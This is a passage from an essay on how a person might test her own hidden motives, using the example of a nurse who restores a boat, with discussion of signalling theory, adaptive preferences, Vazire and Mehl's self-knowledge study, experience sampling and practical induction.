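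Simler and Hanson apply it to ten areas of life, including education. Following the economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson concludes that students are mainly showing employers and others how intelligent, hard-working and conformist they are, though people usually say they go to school to learn. He points out that students forget most of what they study, and that bartenders with degrees earn more than bartenders without them. The final year of high school and the final year of college each add about three times as much to a person's pay as other years do, though students don't learn more in them. When Hanson worked near Stanford University, he often sat in on classes without registering or paying. Nobody minded, and one professor wrote him a letter of recommendation. He thinks that if people mainly wanted to learn, universities would have to keep unregistered visitors out. He doesn't deny that students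 also learn things and sometimes want to, and learning works as a cover story because it is partly true.

Overcoming Bias' *A LONG review of Elephant in the Brain* is Hanson's answer to a review of the book by the blogger Artir Kel. Kel thinks that other explanations fit the facts. For instance, most people don't know they could walk into a Stanford class, and those who do may not want to freeload. Hanson replies that anyone can explain one odd fact at a time, but each explanation adds an assumption, and all of the assumptions have to be true. If three independent assumptions each have a probability of 0.5, the probability that all are true is 0.125, but if each has a probability of 0.9, it is 0.73. Kel thinks his assumptions are well established, so counting them doesn't settle the argument.

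His more important objection is that even a correct evolutionary explanation of a behavior doesn't reveal anyone's motives. Parents' love for their children helps spread the parents' genes, but a father who gets up at three in the morning to comfort his son isn't trying to spread his genes. Hanson answers that he and Simler use "motive" to mean the purposes a behavior achieves, and that they don't say how far people are unaware of these purposes or lying about them. That makes their theory much less threatening to the nurse. If hard, visible work impressed our ancestors' neighbors, this may help explain why people enjoy such work. But to show that the nurse works on the boat to impress people, someone would need evidence that wanting to impress them is part of what moves her.

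The suspicion is still worth testing. Seliger (2018), a blog post about the book *The Elephant in the Brain*, quotes the book's claim that audiences pay more for live theatre than for films partly because performing live is a handicap, which makes a good performance more impressive. Somebody who restores a boat with hand tools has accepted a similar handicap. Seliger suggests asking whether you are doing something in the way that works best or in the way that sends a signal. The nurse uses a power sander, which is slight evidence that she isn't signalling.

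### Driven, or short of choices

An aim can be suspect without being selfish. A man who checks the stove twenty times before leaving home has a strong urge to check it, but he gets only brief relief from checking, not pleasure, and would be delighted to lose the urge. The American neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting something from liking it, and argues that in addiction the wanting can grow while the liking stays the same or fades. The strength of the nurse's pull towards the shed is therefore poor evidence that the work is good for her. The fact that she is often cold and frustrated there doesn't settle the question either, since people who love difficult work are often frustrated by it. She could ask what she would miss if the pull disappeared. If she would miss the smell of the oak and the sight of a closed seam, she likes the work as well as wanting to do it, unlike the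 man with the stove.

People can also come to want something because they couldn't have anything else. *Sour Grapes* (1983), by the philosopher Jon Elster, takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called such a preference adaptive. He distinguished it from a deliberate effort to be content with what one has, since the fox doesn't know he has adjusted his tastes. Suppose the nurse once wanted to spend a year at sea but stayed to look after her parents when they fell ill. She now says that long voyages never appealed to her and that a boat in a shed suits her better. She may be right, or she may have adjusted her tastes without knowing it, as the fox did.

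To find out, somebody has to make a long voyage possible for the nurse. If her hospital offered her a year's leave and she started reading about the Azores, her indifference to voyages was probably adaptive. If she had tried a long voyage and disliked it, the offer shouldn't change her mind. But an aim that begins as an adaptation can still be a good one. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum has written about oppressed people who stop wanting what they are denied, but she also points out that children who wish they could fly like birds are better off when they give up the wish. The nurse may have taken up the boat for lack of anything better and come to love it.

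### Why silence is a poor warning sign

These problems can also affect aims that people state clearly. Kant's doubts are about people who say they acted from duty, and Hanson's are about students who say they came to learn. The fox says he leaves the grapes because they are sour, and a heavy drinker may say he goes to the bar for the company.

If Hanson is right about the press secretary, a discreditable motive should normally come with a respectable explanation. The nurse had none ready until her colleague pressed her, so in this respect she looks less suspicious than an owner who announces at once that she is preserving the nation's maritime heritage. The nurse's silence is therefore not evidence against her. It is only weak evidence in her favour, because perhaps nobody had accused her of anything and she had never needed an explanation.

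Her colleague would have more reason to be suspicious if the boat regularly excused her from something she dreads, or if other people bore most of the burden. He might also wonder why she gets angry when he asks about Tuesdays but not when he asks about Thursdays. These facts wouldn't prove that she had a bad motive, but they would give him a reason to check, even if she had a fluent explanation.

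### Asking people who know her

Most people assume they know themselves better than anyone else does. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008), Vazire and Mehl asked 61 people about 25 everyday behaviors. For every behavior except laughing, the respondents expected a person to be a better judge of how much she did it than her friends and family.

Vazire and Mehl then tested this. Eighty students rated how much they did various things compared with the average person, and friends, parents and partners rated them too. For four days the students wore a small recorder that switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, and they couldn't tell when it was running. Research assistants listened to about 300 recordings per student, or two and a half hours of sound, and noted when the student was arguing, laughing, watching television and so on.

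| | Student's own rating | Combined rating by people who knew the student |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with the recordings, 20 behaviors | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Arguing | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Watching television | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Attending class | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Talking one-on-one | −0.06 | 0.25 |

The students and their acquaintances were equally accurate on average, and a single friend did almost as well, with an average correlation of 0.23. But the students and their acquaintances were accurate about different things. The differences in accuracy were statistically significant for arguing, attending class and talking one-on-one, though in 20 comparisons one such difference could easily be chance. Combining the two ratings raised the average correlation to 0.33. All the correlations are modest, partly because four days is a short time and people may disagree about what the average person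 does.

Morris and colleagues found that people described their own choices better than observers did, but those observers had only a record of the choices. Vazire and Mehl asked people who had known the students for years. The two studies also measured different things. Vazire and Mehl's recorders could detect an argument but not the motive for it. Vazire and Mehl acknowledge that their method misses inner experience, so their results can't show that the nurse's husband knows her motives as well as she does.

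He may still have noticed a pattern that she has missed, such as her going to the shed more often after his mother visits. He has his own reasons for preferring some explanations to others, so she should ask him what she does before asking him why. She should also ask someone who has nothing to gain from the answer. Vazire has argued that people's self-knowledge should be good for relatively neutral characteristics. Wanting to avoid your husband is not neutral, so this is one area where another person's view might help most.

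### Recording experience as it happens

The nurse could also collect evidence that isn't available to anyone else. She could carry a beeper, like the woman Schwitzgebel and Hurlburt studied, and note what she is doing and how she feels whenever it sounds. In this method, which psychologists call experience sampling, people report on particular, recent moments, as Ericsson and Simon recommended. In a study that Vazire and Mehl discuss, people carried a beeper for eight days and rated their emotions four times a day. Their descriptions of their own personalities predicted these ratings better than their acquaintances' descriptions did. However, the self-descriptions had an advantage because the same people also supplied the ratings.

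Suppose that after a month the nurse's mood averages 7 out of 10 in the shed, at a friend's house, and at home alone, but 4 at home with her husband. The shed doesn't seem to improve her mood more than other places away from him, and the evenings with him seem to be the problem. If her mood averages 8 in the shed and 5 everywhere else, it is more likely that she enjoys the boat itself.

She can't infer her motive directly from these averages. She might go to the shed mainly on days when she is already cheerful, or be unhappy around her husband because they argue about the boat. And as Berridge's distinction suggests, people can be strongly drawn to things that do little to improve their mood. But if she believes she goes for the peace and quiet, and her notes show that she is most cheerful when another boatbuilder drops in, she has learned something she probably wouldn't have discovered by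 thinking about it.

### Changing one thing at a time

The nurse can test whether some feature of the work is what attracts her by removing it and seeing whether the work still attracts her. She could start by asking herself whether she would continue if nobody knew about the boat, but she might guess wrong, so it would be better to try it. For two months she could post no photographs, invite nobody to the shed, and tell her colleague that she would rather not discuss it.

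If she started going less often, the audience must have mattered, but if she carried on as before, she doesn't need one. Simler and Hanson could say that a taste for impressive work evolved for showing off and now operates in private too. Even if that explains where her taste came from, the experiment would still have shown that she wasn't trying to impress anyone. Zhang (2021), reviewing their book in *Frontiers in Psychology*, mentions a similar finding that people who spent money on others were happier than people who spent it on themselves, whether or not a third party knew. Zhang thinks that hidden motives can't satisfactorily explain this, though the result shows only that giving feels good without an audience, not why people give.

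Next, suppose a boatyard offered to finish the boat for free, to her standard, while she was away for a month. If she would be delighted, she mainly wants to have a boat. If she would feel robbed, she wants something she gets from doing the work, which could be the craft, the solitude or the time away from home. To tell these apart, she could spend a few weeks making the cabin doors in her garage while her husband is in the house. If she works on them just as eagerly, she probably isn't trying to get away from him.

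Finally, she could try getting the same exercise elsewhere. If she joined a rowing club two evenings a week and stopped missing the boat on those evenings, that wouldn't prove she had wanted exercise, because the club would also get her out of the house and give her company. A rowing machine in the spare room would provide only the exercise. If the club can replace the shed but the machine can't, exercise isn't what she was after. Since she already drives past a swimming pool, she will probably find that neither can replace the shed.

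The method can mislead her when she has more than one motive. Suppose her love of the craft and her wish to get out of the house would each be enough to bring her to the shed. If she removes one, the other still brings her, so testing them separately would lead her to conclude that neither matters. She would have to remove both to see their effect. If instead she needs both motives to go, removing either one would keep her at home, and whichever she tested first would look like the whole explanation.

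She is also only one person, and other things change from month to month. If she stops talking about the boat in November and goes less often, the cold may be the reason. She can partly deal with this by talking about the boat for two weeks, keeping quiet for the next two, and repeating the cycle several times. Even then, she can only learn what attracts her now, and she may have bought the hull for a different reason, such as to impress someone she no longer knows.

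### Talking it over

A friend or therapist can ask questions that the nurse wouldn't ask herself. When she starts to generalise, they can bring her back to a particular evening. They can also notice that she describes every part of the day except the hour before she leaves the house, or suggest a motive that has never occurred to her.

A person's agreement with a suggested aim isn't strong evidence that the suggestion is right, since people readily accept reasons that had nothing to do with what they did. Sigmund Freud thought that a patient would overcome his problems only if the analyst's interpretations matched something real in him, so recovery would confirm them. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected that patients may accept an interpretation, and even get better, because the analyst has persuaded them of it. A patient's resistance doesn't confirm an interpretation either, because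 people also reject false ones.

Eugene Gendlin, an American philosopher and psychotherapist, developed a method that suits people who can't find words. The client attends to a vague bodily sense of the whole situation and tries out words or phrases until one fits, which she feels as a distinct easing. This may well help the nurse describe how the shed feels to her. But people who explained choices they had never made were as confident as people who explained real ones, so the feeling that a phrase fits can't establish why she goes there.

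Conversation is most useful for producing guesses that she can test in other ways. Her therapist might suggest that she goes to the shed to avoid being asked about having children. They can then agree on what they would expect to see if this were true. For example, she might stay at home more in the weeks after she and her husband have talked about it.

### Trying it and noticing the response

When Nguyen changed his goal in climbing after noticing how his days went, he was doing what Elijah Millgram calls practical induction. In a 1997 book of that name, Millgram argues that people learn what matters much as they learn other things, by generalising from many experiences. For Millgram, pleasure is a sign that something is going well, much as seeing a red patch is a sign that something is red. He argues that people who could only work out how to satisfy their existing desires would do badly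 in new situations, because nothing would have prepared them to want the right things.

If the nurse thinks the boat might be for sailing, she should go sailing more than once, because a single calm Saturday or day of seasickness is a small sample. She should go in different weather and with different people, and write down what she enjoyed before she has had time to decide what it means. She could then do the same with an afternoon teaching her niece to use a hand plane.

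Her responses can also mislead her. Many good things are unpleasant for beginners, and someone who has adapted to having few choices may be content with very little. Practical induction also answers a different question from the other methods. If she loves sailing, she has found a justifying reason to launch the boat, but she hasn't learned what has kept her in the shed for ten years. She may not need to know that if she only wants to decide what to do with the boat.

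Hubacher Haerle argues in his thesis, *Action, Motive, and Self-Knowledge* (2024), that inquiry into one's motives has limits, and that sometimes the only rational option is to accept uncertainty about them. As with the choice about the cabin, the nurse could stop investigating once all the remaining explanations would lead her to do the same thing next. If one of them is that she is avoiding her husband, she doesn't have to confirm it before asking him whether he minds her being out four nights a week, because his answer will matter whatever her motive is.
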